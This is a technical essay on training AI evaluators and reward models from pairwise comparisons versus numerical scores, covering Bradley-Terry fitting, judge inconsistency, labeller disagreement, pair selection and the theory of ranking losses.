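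In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models judge the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict for that pair. One judge, GPT-4o-mini, favoured whichever answer came first on 21 of the 29 pairs. When the judges scored the answers separately, the average difference was only 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other.

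Yagubyan chose pairs that were close in quality, and the Bradley-Terry model predicts that verdicts on such pairs will split. Fifty verdicts that split 28 to 22 correctly record a near-tie, whereas a single verdict would record a win. In Yagubyan's data, it took 11 repeats for a majority vote to match the 50-verdict majority with 95% probability.

These judges are well behind today's best models, so the exact rates will have changed. Still, the advantage that comparisons had with Mechanical Turk workers does not automatically carry over to model judges. Anyone who uses model comparisons should at least show each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of judgments.

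### What a comparison leaves out

Comparing two terrible answers produces the same label as comparing two excellent ones, unless labellers have an extra option such as Rho and Lee's "neither". Wang and colleagues offered a similar option but excluded those labels when training their Bradley-Terry models.

A comparison also doesn't show how much the difference matters. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) contrasts an answer that fixes a spelling mistake with one that fixes dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would prefer the corrected version in both cases, so the win rates are nearly the same and the Bradley-Terry model treats the improvements as equally large. The paper proves that no algorithm using only comparisons can always find the best language model, because comparisons don't show which prompts to prioritize when improving one makes another worse.

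Their remedy is to ask labellers how much they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. If $v$ is the stated amount, the evaluator minimizes

$$(s_w-s_l-v)^2,$$

which is regression on the score gap, with a measured target for each pair. Five labellers gave more than 25,000 such values and reported that each took 6% to 10% longer than a plain choice. That is a small price if labellers can put consistent amounts on differences between answers. On held-out pairs, a model trained on the amounts predicted them with 56% less squared error than one trained on plain choices. This shows that the amounts contain real information, though only the first model had learned from labels in those units.

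Ties are awkward because the Bradley-Terry model has only two outcomes. If many people have to choose between equally good candidates, their votes split evenly and the fitted gap is correctly near zero, but if only one person chooses, the data set records a win even though neither candidate is better.

Comparisons can also form cycles (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A), which a single score per candidate can't reproduce. If all three wins are equally frequent, the pairwise logistic loss is lowest when the three scores are equal. Tripathi and colleagues found inconsistent triples in 7.6% to 10.8% of cases with two Llama 3 judges. Combining labels from several people can also produce cycles, even when each person is consistent. If three labellers rank the candidates A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *The Representation-Rationalizability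 Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that, for general preferences, the probability of at least one such cycle approaches 1 as the number of labellers grows.

### When labellers disagree

People often disagree about answers for reasons that the evaluator can't see. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls these reasons "hidden context". Its example is an assistant that advises American students on applying to college. Most of the assistant's users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. For the other users, that information is extremely valuable.

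Suppose seven of ten students are well off, and each student would get the following benefit from three possible answers. The numbers are invented. Students compare two answers at a time and always pick the one that benefits them more, and every pair comes up equally often.

| Answer | Benefit to each of 7 well-off students | Benefit to each of 3 low-income students | Average benefit | Average win rate | Bradley-Terry score |
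|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay advice | 6 | 2 | 4.8 | 70% | 0.58 |
| Campus visits | 5 | 3 | 4.4 | 50% | 0 |
| Pell Grants | 4 | 10 | 5.8 | 30% | −0.58 |

The Pell Grant answer has the highest average benefit and the lowest Bradley-Terry score. If the students rated the answers honestly on a shared scale, regression with MSE would rank it first, because the average minimizes squared error.

The Bradley-Terry scores follow the average win rate, which is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. To see why, set the derivative of the pairwise logistic loss with respect to $s_i$ to zero. With every pair equally frequent, this gives

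$$\sum_{j\neq i}\sigma(s_i-s_j)=\sum_{j\neq i}P(i\text{ beats }j).$$

The model's predicted wins for each candidate must add up to the candidate's actual wins. For essay advice, the predicted wins are $\sigma(0.58)+\sigma(1.15)\approx0.64+0.76=1.4$ and the actual wins are $0.7+0.7=1.4$. A higher score means more predicted wins, so the scores must rank the candidates in the same order as their total win rates.

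A different loss function cannot fix this. If the low-income students valued the Pell Grant answer at 5 instead of 10, they would make exactly the same choices, but the answer's average benefit would fall to 4.3, the lowest of the three. Because both situations produce the same comparisons, no algorithm can use them to tell which answer is best on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this impossibility in general. They also prove that the Bradley-Terry order does match the average when the disagreement behaves like noise with the same distribution for every answer. They warn, however, that averages give the most weight to the people with the most extreme preferences.

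Hidden context can come from the labeling instructions as well as from the labelers. One data set from Anthropic combines comparisons for helpfulness with comparisons for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested evaluators on pairs consisting of a safe answer and a harmful answer to a "jailbreak", a prompt designed to trick a model into misbehaving. An evaluator trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher 3.7% of the time, compared with 25.1% for one trained on the combined data. They then trained evaluators that output a range of possible scores for each answer, and judged each answer by the low end of its range. In the better version, this cut the rate to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. If the data set records who gave each label and by what criterion, developers can model the disagreement directly.

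*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how bad the problem can get. It assumes that each user follows the Bradley-Terry model with their own utilities, so the win rates carry some information about the strength of preferences. It defines distortion as the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method delivers. When each user gives one comparison, every method has a worst-case distortion of at least about $\beta/2$, where $\beta$ measures how reliably users pick the answer they prefer. For the Borda count, and so for Bradley-Terry training, the worst case is at least about $\beta$.

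Nash learning from human feedback achieves $\beta/2$. It trains a policy to do at least as well as any alternative policy in head-to-head comparisons, so it doesn't need a single score for each answer. It is therefore an alternative to a learned evaluator rather than a way to train one.

Asking the same user repeatedly about the same task would reveal more about the strength of each preference. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies how many repeats this takes. Existing data sets contain little such repetition. One public collection from January 2024 has 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

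The Borda count also depends on which other candidates are in the pool. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which two people rank three colours red, green, blue, and three people rank them blue, red, green. Red comes first because it wins 7 of its 10 pairwise votes, while blue wins 6. Without green, which nobody ranks first, blue wins by three votes to two. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that language models produce many near-duplicate answers, which can change the scores of the other answers in the same way. Removing near-duplicates before collecting labels avoids some of this distortion and saves money.

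### Choosing which pairs to buy

A group of 100 candidates has 4,950 pairs, so labellers usually compare only some of them. If a judge never produced cycles (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A), a standard sorting algorithm could rank all 100 with roughly 660 comparisons, inferring most of the order from earlier results. Model judges do produce cycles, so those inferences are unreliable. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) therefore treats the computation needed to sort $N$ texts as proportional to $N^2$, compared with $N$ for scoring them separately.

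Estimating scores from a well-chosen subset of pairs takes fewer comparisons than labelling every pair, but the accuracy depends on the shape of the comparison graph, which links the candidates that are compared with each other. Suppose labellers compare all pairs within each of two sets of 50 candidates, but only one pair across the sets. If 10,000 comparisons are spread evenly over these 2,451 pairs, only about four link the two sets, and the difference in level between the two sets' scores has to be estimated from those four. Shah and colleagues show that, with $n$ candidates, $m$ comparisons and noise level $\sigma$, the bound on the total squared error grows as $n^3\sigma^2/m$ for such a graph and as $n^2\sigma^2/m$ for a graph of all possible pairs.

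A much sparser graph can match the full one if it has no bottleneck. Comparing each candidate with a fixed number of randomly chosen others usually produces such a graph. With six opponents each, 100 candidates need only 300 different pairs.

Random pairing wastes some labels on lopsided pairs. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, avoid this with a schedule borrowed from chess tournaments. They use a language model to compare several attempts at the same programming task:

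1. With fewer than five attempts, the model compares every pair.
2. With $n\geq5$ attempts, it compares them in rounds. There are $\lceil\log_2 n\rceil+2$ rounds, or $n-1$ if that is fewer, and each attempt appears at most once per round.
3. Each round pairs attempts with similar numbers of wins, and avoids rematches where possible.
4. The model sees the two attempts in random order and labels its preference as slight, clear or strong, which sets the weight of that comparison.
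5. A Bradley-Terry fit turns the results into scores. A penalty on large scores keeps an unbeaten attempt from getting an infinite one.

This saves nothing with six attempts, but with eight it takes 20 comparisons instead of 28. By the same formula, 100 attempts would need 450 comparisons instead of 4,950.

This schedule suits a single judge with one set of criteria. Random pairing is safer with many labellers who want different things, because the match between Bradley-Terry scores and the Borda count depends on every pair being equally likely to come up. Gölz and colleagues show that if the choice of one candidate in a pair depends on the other, and RLHF keeps the policy close to its starting point, as it normally does, the worst-case distortion is unbounded for every value of $\beta$.

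## Do comparisons need less data?

Anyone who has numerical scores can turn them into comparisons without collecting new labels, by recording which of two candidates has the higher score. A set of $n$ scored candidates yields $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so 1,000 scores become 499,500 comparisons. If every comparison counted as a separate training example, a pairwise loss would have about 500 times as much data as regression.

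Chrestien and colleagues make this argument for search heuristics. They start from standard bounds on how far an evaluator's error on new data can exceed its error on the training data. The bound shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{\ln n_p}/\sqrt{n_p}$ for a ranking loss trained on $n_p$ pairs, and as $\sqrt{\ln n}/(\sqrt{n}-\sqrt{\ln n})$ for regression on $n$ states. These rates are nearly the same, but they then substitute $n_p\approx n^2$, which turns the ranking rate into $\sqrt{2\ln n}/n$. With 10,000 states, the rates are about 0.0004 for ranking and 0.03 for regression.

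They call the rates "illustrative" because the bounds assume independent examples, but states from the same problem are not independent. The bounds also differ in form, since the ranking bound adds a term to the training error, while the regression bound multiplies the training error by a factor slightly above 1. Taken literally, the regression bound implies that a heuristic with zero training error also has zero error on new states, which would make regression clearly better.

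The more serious problem is the substitution itself, because $n^2$ pairs made from $n$ labels are not $n^2$ pieces of evidence.

### Pairs that share labels

The differences between labels are not independent. With three labels, $y_1-y_3=(y_1-y_2)+(y_2-y_3)$, and with $n$ labels, the $n-1$ consecutive differences determine all the rest. Pairs also share noise, so one badly wrong label out of 1,000 affects 999 pairs.

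Suppose one candidate in ten is worse than all the ordinary ones, but an evaluator scores these bad candidates above everything else. It makes no other mistakes. It therefore misorders a pair exactly when the pair contains one bad candidate and one ordinary one, which happens 18% of the time. Here is how precisely 1,000 labelled candidates can estimate that 18%:

| Pairs used | Standard error |
|---|---|
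| 500 pairs with no candidate in common | 1.7 percentage points |
| All 499,500 pairs | 1.5 percentage points |
| 499,500 independent pairs (hypothetical) | 0.05 percentage points |

Using every pair helps a little, but far less than you would expect from the number of pairs. The count of misordered pairs depends only on how many of the 1,000 candidates are bad, and making more pairs from the same candidates adds no information about that.

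An average over all the pairs in a sample is called a U-statistic. Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis (2008), in *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics*, use the theory of these averages to work out how fast ranking error falls. Let $U$ be the share of misordered pairs in the sample and $\theta$ the share in the whole population. For each candidate $i$, let $h(i)$ be the chance that the evaluator misorders $i$ and a random opponent, minus $\theta$. In the example, $h$ is $0.9-0.18=0.72$ for a bad candidate and $0.1-0.18=-0.08$ for an ordinary one. The Hoeffding decomposition then splits the sampling error in two:

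$$U-\theta=\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}h(i)+W$$

The sum is an ordinary average over $n$ independent candidates, so it typically shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The remainder $W$, which comes from the particular pairings, shrinks as $1/n$. The pair-counting argument in effect treats the whole error as if it shrank as fast as $W$.

Clémençon and colleagues prove that if an evaluator is chosen to misorder as few training pairs as possible, its error exceeds that of the best available evaluator by at most order $\sqrt{V/n}$. $V$ measures how flexible the set of available evaluators is, and $n$ is the number of candidates. The same bound holds if training uses only $n/2$ pairs that share no candidates.

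Faster rates, close to $1/n$, are possible when noise rarely obscures the order, as with exact labels or with good-or-bad labels where the probability of "good" varies smoothly across candidates. Using all the pairs matters in the second case, because with disjoint pairs the same proof would require any two candidates' probabilities to differ by some fixed minimum, which is a much stronger condition. Ordinary classification, which needs no pairs, has similar fast rates under comparable noise conditions.

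The ranking loss that Chrestien and colleagues use to train heuristics does get some extra data, but by using more states rather than by counting pairs. A solved problem gives the exact remaining cost for states on the solution path, and the regression loss in their comparison uses only those states. The ranking loss also uses neighbouring states off the path, whose remaining costs are unknown, because it only requires that the search prefer the path. Regression could use those states too, but only after the problem had been solved from each of them.

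### The comparisons inside MSE

MSE already contains every pairwise difference. Write $e_i=s_i-y_i$ for the error on candidate $i$ and $\bar e$ for the mean error. Expanding the square and summing over all $n^2$ ordered pairs, including each candidate with itself, gives

$$\sum_{i,j}(e_i-e_j)^2=2n\sum_i e_i^2-2\Big(\sum_i e_i\Big)^2=2n^2\,\text{MSE}-2n^2\bar e^{\,2}.$$

Dividing by $2n^2$ and rearranging gives

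$$\text{MSE}=\bar e^{\,2}+\frac{1}{2n^2}\sum_{i,j}(e_i-e_j)^2.$$

MSE is therefore the squared mean error plus half the average squared difference between errors. The difference $e_i-e_j$ is the error in the score gap, because it equals $(s_i-s_j)-(y_i-y_j)$.

The MSEs of the two evaluators from the four-solution example break down very differently. Evaluator A's errors were all 3, so its gaps are all exact and its MSE of 9 is entirely squared mean error. Evaluator B's errors were −1, −0.6, 0.6 and 0, with a mean of −0.25 and a squared mean of 0.0625. The squared differences between its six pairs of errors add up to 5.88, or 11.76 when each pair counts in both directions, so the gaps contribute $11.76/(2\times16)=0.3675$. The two terms add up to B's MSE of 0.43, about 85% of which comes from the gaps.

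Replacing MSE with the pairwise logistic loss therefore involves three separate changes:

- It drops the offset, by removing $\bar e^{\,2}$ for each group.
- It drops the size of the gaps and keeps only which candidate is better.
- It replaces the squared penalty with the logistic curve, which grows only linearly for badly misordered pairs.

Each change can help or hurt, and a developer can make the first without the other two. An experiment that compares MSE with Bradley-Terry training makes all three at once, so it can't show which one caused the result.

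### When the offset misleads regression

Dropping the offset can let an evaluator learn the right ranking when regression would teach it the wrong one. Suppose an evaluator scores answers using a single feature, such as length in hundreds of words. Prompt P is easy, so its answers are short and get high scores. Prompt Q is hard, so its answers are long and get low scores. Within each prompt, the longer answer is better.

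| | Feature | Labelled score | Score from pooled regression | Score from within-prompt differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, answer 1 | 1 | 8 | 8.7 | 1 |
| P, answer 2 | 2 | 9 | 6.9 | 2 |
| Q, answer 1 | 3 | 3 | 5.1 | 3 |
| Q, answer 2 | 4 | 4 | 3.3 | 4 |

Fitting a straight line to all four labels with MSE gives $10.5-1.8x$, whose negative slope puts both pairs in the wrong order. Within each prompt, the score rises by 1 when the feature rises by 1, so regression on within-prompt differences gives a slope of +1 and orders both pairs correctly.

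The pooled line is the correct least-squares fit. Its MSE is 2.45, while the best line with a slope of +1 misses every label by 3.5 and has an MSE of 12.25. The difference in level between the two prompts is so large that fitting it lowers the MSE, even though the line then gets the order within each prompt wrong. More data of the same kind would give the same slope.

A model that can read the prompt can avoid this problem. If the line has a separate intercept for each prompt, MSE gives a slope of +1, with intercepts of 7 for P and 0 for Q. When every prompt has the same number of answers, regression with separate intercepts gives the same slope as regression on all the within-prompt differences. A reward model built on a language model doesn't have separate intercepts, but it can learn to predict them if the text shows which prompts are hard. It can't do this if the offset comes from something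 outside the text, such as a harsh labeller.

Fitting a separate intercept for each prompt uses up one label per prompt, which is half the data when each prompt has two answers. Predicting the intercept from the text can take fewer labels, because the model applies what it learns on one prompt to similar ones. But this requires many different prompts, since more answers to the same prompt don't help estimate the levels of other prompts. Taking differences also uses up one label per prompt, even when all the prompts share the same offset and there is no variation between prompts to remove. Regression can also use prompts with a single scored answer, which produce no within-prompt pairs.

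A simple case shows where the balance lies. Suppose there is one feature, which varies as much within prompts as between them, and the offsets have nothing to do with it. The offsets then don't bias the slope, but they do add noise to it. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the noise in each label, $\tau^2$ the variance of the offsets, $v$ the variance of the feature, and $k$ the number of answers per prompt. With $N$ labels in total, the variance of the estimated slope is approximately

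$$\frac{\sigma^2+\tau^2}{Nv}\ \text{ for pooled regression},\qquad \frac{k}{k-1}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{Nv}\ \text{ for differences}.$$

Differences are more precise when $\tau^2>\sigma^2/(k-1)$, where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the offsets, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the label noise, and $k$ is the number of answers per prompt. With two answers per prompt, $\tau$ must exceed $\sigma$, but with ten it only needs to exceed $\sigma/3$.

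### What the size of a gap is worth

Going from numerical differences to "which is better" always discards information. How much it discards depends on the noise.

Suppose the true gap between two candidates is $g$, and the difference between their labels is $g$ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$. Fisher information measures how precisely data can determine an unknown quantity, and here the labelled difference carries $1/s^2$ of it about $g$. The sign of the difference is positive with probability $\Phi(g/s)$, where $\Phi$ is the Gaussian cumulative distribution function. The standard formula for a yes-or-no outcome gives the share of the information that the sign retains, with $\varphi$ as the Gaussian density:

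$$\frac{\varphi(g/s)^2}{\Phi(g/s)\,\big(1-\Phi(g/s)\big)}$$

At $g=0$ the numerator is $1/(2\pi)$ and the denominator is $1/4$, so the share is $2/\pi$, or about 64%. A developer who keeps only the signs would need about 57% more pairs to estimate a small gap equally well.

| True gap, in units of the noise | Information retained by the sign |
|---|---|
| 0 | 64% |
| 1 | 44% |
| 2 | 13% |
| 3 | 1.5% |

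The loss at wide gaps matters less for ranking, because the order there is already nearly certain. It matters a great deal for uses that need gap sizes, such as averaging over uncertain outcomes.

The 64% figure applies when each label appears in only one pair. Making more pairs recovers some of the information that the signs discard. Suppose a developer has scored many answers that cite a source and equally many that don't, and wants to know how much a citation adds. If the developer pairs off the two sets, using each answer once, the signs retain 64% of the information about a small effect. Comparing every answer in one set with every answer in the other retains $3/\pi$, about 95%, which is the classical efficiency of the rank-sum test. The extra pairs bring the signs close to what regression on the original scores would achieve, but can't take them past it.

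This all assumes Gaussian noise. When large errors are more common, squared error gives them too much weight, and the case for using signs is stronger. If the noise in the difference follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, the sign keeps all the information about a small gap, while averaging the differences uses only half of it. Signs also stay the same if labellers stretch or compress the scale. This fits the robot experiments of Christiano and colleagues, where comparisons beat exact totals whose sizes varied widely.

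Dropping the sizes of the score gaps can also help a model that isn't flexible enough to fit the scores. In the earlier example of the two projects, squared error penalized an exaggerated gap as heavily as a reversed one. A loss that uses only the order lets the model exaggerate some gaps if that puts more pairs in the right order.

Chrestien and colleagues conjecture that ranking is easier to learn because strictly increasing transformations preserve the order, so many more functions are acceptable. They say a precise theorem would be difficult to prove. The argument is plausible when the order is simple but the scores follow a complicated curve. It has little force when the model can fit both the order and the scores.

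### A theory of when differences help

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, ask when pairwise training leads to better decisions even when numerical scores are available. They compare MSE on the labels with MSE on the differences between labels for the same prompt. Both methods use the same numerical labels, and neither uses the signs of the differences or the logistic curve, so the comparison isolates the effect of dropping the per-prompt offset.

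The data consist of $N_x$ random prompts with $N_a$ answers each, all written by one fixed policy, for a total of $N=N_xN_a$ labels. The main assumption is that the true reward for answer $a$ to prompt $x$ has the form

$$r(x,a)=f(x,a)+b(x),$$

where $f$ is a function that the evaluator can represent and $b$ is an offset that can depend on the prompt in any way. In the two-prompt example, $f$ is the feature itself, and $b$ is 7 for P and 0 for Q. Let $\varepsilon$ be the lowest MSE against the true rewards that the evaluator could reach with unlimited data. In the example it is 2.45.

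Lee and colleagues bound the evaluator's squared error after removing each prompt's mean error, since only the remainder affects the order. A bound $\gamma^2$ on this error also limits the regret, which is the average true reward lost by choosing the top-scoring answer instead of the best one:

$$\text{regret}\le 2\sqrt{C-1}\;\gamma$$

The coverage coefficient $C$ is large when the evaluator might select answers that the data-collecting policy rarely generates. If that policy generates such an answer 1% of the time, $C$ is 100 and the multiplier is about 20.

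Their first theorem covers an evaluator chosen from a finite list. Leaving out constants and a factor that grows with the logarithm of the list's length, the bounds are

$$\text{labels: }\ \varepsilon+\frac{F^2+FR}{N_x}+\frac{\sigma^2}{N},\qquad\quad \text{differences: }\ \frac{F^2}{N_x}+\frac{\sigma^2+FR}{N}.$$

Here $R$ is the largest possible reward, $F$ is the largest score that any evaluator on the list can give, and $\sigma^2$ bounds the noise variance. Using differences removes $\varepsilon$, a term in the bound for labels that more data does not reduce. It also divides the term $FR$ by the number of labels instead of the number of prompts, which helps when large offsets make $R$ much bigger than $F$.

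Neither bound includes the number of pairs. Both methods also keep the term $F^2/N_x$, so writing more answers to the same prompts can't fully replace collecting new prompts. With the identity above, we can compute the squared loss over all 4,950 pairs in a group of 100 from just the 100 errors, after subtracting their mean.

Lee and colleagues also construct a case in which regression on labels falls short of the best reward by a fixed amount, no matter how many prompts the training data contains. On the same data, the probability that regression on differences finds the best answers approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of prompts grows.

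Those results favour differences, but the ones for linear evaluators are mixed. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of $d$ features, of which $d_C$ directions vary between answers to the same prompt. When there is no troublesome offset, and given enough prompts, the bounds are approximately

$$\text{labels: }\ \frac{\sigma^2 d}{N}+\frac{R^2\alpha_0^2\,d}{N^2},\qquad\quad \text{differences: }\ \frac{\sigma^2 d_C}{N}+\frac{R^2\alpha_C^2\,d_C}{N^2}.$$

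A sharper analysis in the same paper gives regression on labels a first term at least as small as the one for differences. Without that analysis, the first term looks better for differences, because $d_C$ is never larger than $d$. The second term depends on $\alpha_0$, which is large when informative features are rare, and $\alpha_C$, which is large when informative differences between features are rare.

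One of their examples has a single feature that equals 2 for a fraction $p$ of answers and 1 for the rest, with a reward proportional to the feature. A label on any answer gives the constant of proportionality, up to noise. Comparing two answers with the same feature value gives no information about the constant, and when $p=1\%$, only about 2% of pairs have different values. As a result, $\alpha_C^2$ is about 50 and $\alpha_0^2$ is about 4. Regression on labels has this advantage only because it assumes that a feature of 0 means a reward of 0. If the zero point were unknown, regression would also depend on the rare answers.

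The reverse can also happen, because a rare feature that varies only between prompts makes $\alpha_0$ large but has no effect on differences.

### The experiments of Lee and colleagues

A simulation with 200 prompts and eight answers per prompt shows both effects. There are two kinds of answer, and the better kind depends on the prompt. For each prompt, the data-collecting policy mostly writes one kind, and writes the other with probability $\delta$. The simulation then adds an offset of size $\beta$ that depends only on the prompt. The table shows the regret from training on labels minus the regret from training on differences, so a positive number means that training on differences did better.

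| Chance of the rarer kind ($\delta$) | No offset ($\beta=0$) | $\beta=0.5$ | $\beta=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.839 | −0.815 | −0.569 |
| 0.02 | −0.004 | +0.019 | +0.249 |
| 0.2 | −0.0002 | +0.009 | +0.125 |
| 0.5 | −0.0001 | +0.0002 | +0.005 |

When $\delta$ is 0, no prompt has answers of both kinds, so differences between answers to the same prompt contain no information about which kind is better. Labels still contain that information because they can be compared across prompts. For every other $\delta$, regression on labels does very slightly better when there is no offset, but a moderate offset worsens its results by far more than that margin. This harm nearly disappears at $\delta=0.5$, where the offset no longer correlates with the features.

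It also matters whether the answers to a prompt differ in the features that determine the reward. In a further simulation, Lee and colleagues kept the answers the same but changed which features determined the reward. Training on differences did worse the more the reward depended on the feature that rarely varied within a prompt.

They also tried a weighted mix of the two losses, choosing the weight by testing on held-out prompts. They measured the error in within-prompt differences because the offset distorts the error on labels. For every $\delta$ above 0, the mix performed nearly as well as the better of the two losses, without prior knowledge of the offset. It failed at $\delta=0$, where held-out differences were as uninformative as the training ones. The mix is an easy alternative to choosing a loss in advance for someone with numerical labels and several answers per prompt.

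An experiment with real text used 1,000 prompts from seven data sets, with 1,000 answers to each written by a small Llama model. Three existing reward models labelled the answers. The evaluators were linear functions of the Llama model's internal representation of each answer, trained on 800 prompts and tested on the other 200. With at least 64 labelled answers per prompt, training on differences gave lower regret under all three reward models. With 512 answers, it lowered regret by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%. With fewer than 64 answers, training on differences had no consistent advantage, and 64 is far more than human labellers usually score for one prompt.

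This experiment probably overstates the benefit for a full reward model. A linear function of fixed features can learn only some of each prompt's offset, whereas a language model trained end to end could learn much more. The labels also came from other reward models, and two of the three had learned from preference data, which doesn't determine the offsets.

In the last experiment, which used the logistic loss, Lee and colleagues trained evaluators to guide a search through the steps of competition mathematics problems. They trained the evaluators on either numerical estimates of each step's value or preferences derived from those estimates. With a linear model, the search answered 16 of 100 test problems correctly when trained on preferences and 15 when trained on numerical estimates. With a small neural network, the scores were 13 and 10. They ran the search only once per method, so these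 differences are too small to mean much.

The theorems also depend on the offset being purely additive. If a harsh labeller subtracts two points from every answer, the offset cancels when one score is subtracted from another, but if the labeller also uses a narrower range of scores, the differences are still too small. Lee and colleagues leave open whether their assumption holds for language models, and whether similar tradeoffs exist for the Bradley-Terry loss. Their results are a good argument for removing offsets, which a developer can do while keeping the sizes of the gaps between scores.

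### Comparing upper bounds

Other papers try to prove that ranking losses are better by showing that they have a smaller upper bound on error. *ReNAS* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) does this for an evaluator that predicts how accurate a neural network design will be. Both bounds shrink as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of designs, not pairs, and the MSE bound has a larger constant. But each bound limits how much its own loss can rise between training and new data, and the two rises can't be compared because the losses have different units. For example, recording accuracies as percentages instead of fractions would multiply the MSE by 10,000 without changing any ranking.

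Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, avoid this problem by bounding the same quantity for both losses. They study surrogates for choosing new designs from past tests, and define the ranking error $\mathcal{E}$ as the chance that the surrogate fails to score a random near-optimal design above a random worse one. With $m$ tested designs, their Theorem 5 says that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

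$$\mathcal{E}\le \widehat{\mathcal{E}}_{\text{rank}}+2\mathfrak{R}_{\text{rank}}+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}+\Delta,$$

and their Theorem 7 says that

$$\mathcal{E}\le \frac{8}{\gamma^2}\left(\widehat{\text{MSE}}+2\mathfrak{R}_{\text{MSE}}+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}\right).$$

The hats mark errors on the training data, and each $\mathfrak{R}$ measures the flexibility of the surrogate under the corresponding loss. The constant $\gamma$ is the smallest true gap between a near-optimal design and a worse one. The term $\Delta$ accounts for distribution shift. It is the largest amount by which a surrogate's ranking error could differ between the training pairs and the pairs that matter for the choice.

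Lyu and colleagues conclude that ranking "provably outperforms" MSE when $\gamma$ is small, the ranking loss fits the training data well, and the distribution shift is moderate. But a smaller upper bound on the error doesn't imply a smaller error. To prove that ranking does better, they would need a lower bound on the error with MSE that is higher than the upper bound on the error with the ranking loss.

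The MSE bound can also be extremely loose. Evaluator A put all four solutions in the right order, so its true ranking error is zero. If solution 1 counts as near-optimal and the others as worse, then $\gamma=9-7=2$. A's MSE is 9, so even without the sampling terms the bound is $\frac{8}{4}\times9=18$, although the ranking error is a probability and cannot exceed 1.

The looseness enters at an identifiable step. The proof observes that the surrogate can misorder two designs only if their errors differ by at least $\gamma$. It then replaces the difference between the errors with the sum of their sizes, which counts a shared offset as if it could change the order. Keeping the difference would give

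$$\mathcal{E}\le\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(e-e')^2\big],$$

where $e$ and $e'$ are the errors on the near-optimal design and the worse one. This is zero for evaluator A. It is also never more than half of the corresponding expression in the paper, because $(e-e')^2\le2(e^2+e'^2)$. The factor $8/\gamma^2$ that makes MSE look bad is therefore partly a product of the proof.

Theorem 7 also has no shift term like $\Delta$, although the same shift affects regression. The proof defines the MSE over an equal mixture of near-optimal and worse designs, then bounds it as if the training data came from that mixture. In this field the data usually don't, because the purpose is to find designs better than any tested so far. Adding a shift term would make the MSE bound larger, so the omission doesn't favour ranking. But without one, Theorem 7 doesn't hold in the setting the paper is about, so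 a comparison with it can't show which loss is better there.

Both theorems have the same sampling term, which depends on the $m$ designs, so neither supports the idea that making pairs multiplies the data. Theorem 5 is more useful for showing the risk of a large $\Delta$. If the best designs look nothing like the tested ones, $\Delta$ can be close to 1, and the bound then guarantees nothing, however many pairs the surrogate has learned to order. Lyu and colleagues identify this mismatch as the dominant source of error. Testing new designs close to the best ones can reduce it, unlike making more pairs from the same poor designs.

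## Forming pairs and training on them

An evaluator that scores one candidate at a time can learn from pairs with a short procedure:

```
put the candidates into groups; set some whole groups aside for checking
repeat:
    take a batch of groups
    score every candidate in the batch once
    for each group:
        choose pairs (better, worse) using the labels
        group_loss = average over pairs of log(1 + exp(-(s_better - s_worse)))
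    adjust the parameters to lower the average group_loss
    now and then, compute the loss on the groups set aside
until that loss stops falling
```

Held-out data must consist of whole groups. A candidate usually appears in several pairs, so holding out individual pairs would leave many of their candidates in the training set.

### Choosing the pairs

Pairs normally join candidates from the same group, because pairs across groups mostly teach the evaluator the groups' offsets.

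A group of nine answers has 36 possible pairs. Pairing only the best answer with each of the others, as Tesauro did with the expert's chosen move, gives eight. This suits best-of-N, where the order of the losers doesn't matter, but it relies heavily on one label. If the labeller overrated the top answer, all eight pairs include that answer, compared with eight of 36 when training uses every pair.

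When solutions are labeled only as correct or incorrect, each pair contains one correct and one incorrect solution to the same problem. *SemOPT* (2026) trains a reward model this way to judge whether a program matches the verbal description of an optimization problem. According to the paper, training on pairs instead of separate labels of 1 and 0 enlarges the effective training set and makes the model less prone to fitting surface patterns. The first argument is weak because pairs that share solutions add little new evidence. Pairing also leaves some labels unused, since a problem with only correct or only incorrect solutions produces no pairs.

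Lyu and colleagues choose pairs for a surrogate that has to find designs better than any tested so far. Their "distribution-aware" scheme works as follows:

1. Sort the tested designs by label and split them into the top 20% and the remainder.
2. For 90% of training pairs, draw one design from the top 20% and one from the remainder.
3. For the other 10%, draw both designs from the top 20%.
4. Train with the loss $\max(0,\,0.4-d)$, where $d$ is the score gap. It penalizes any pair whose gap is below a margin of 0.4.

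Of pairs drawn at random, 64% would contain two designs from the remainder, 32% would cross the boundary, and only 4% would contain two top designs. The scheme does not train the evaluator to rank mediocre designs against each other. This makes sense for a search that starts from the top designs and tries to improve them, but less sense for an evaluator that will mostly score mediocre candidates.

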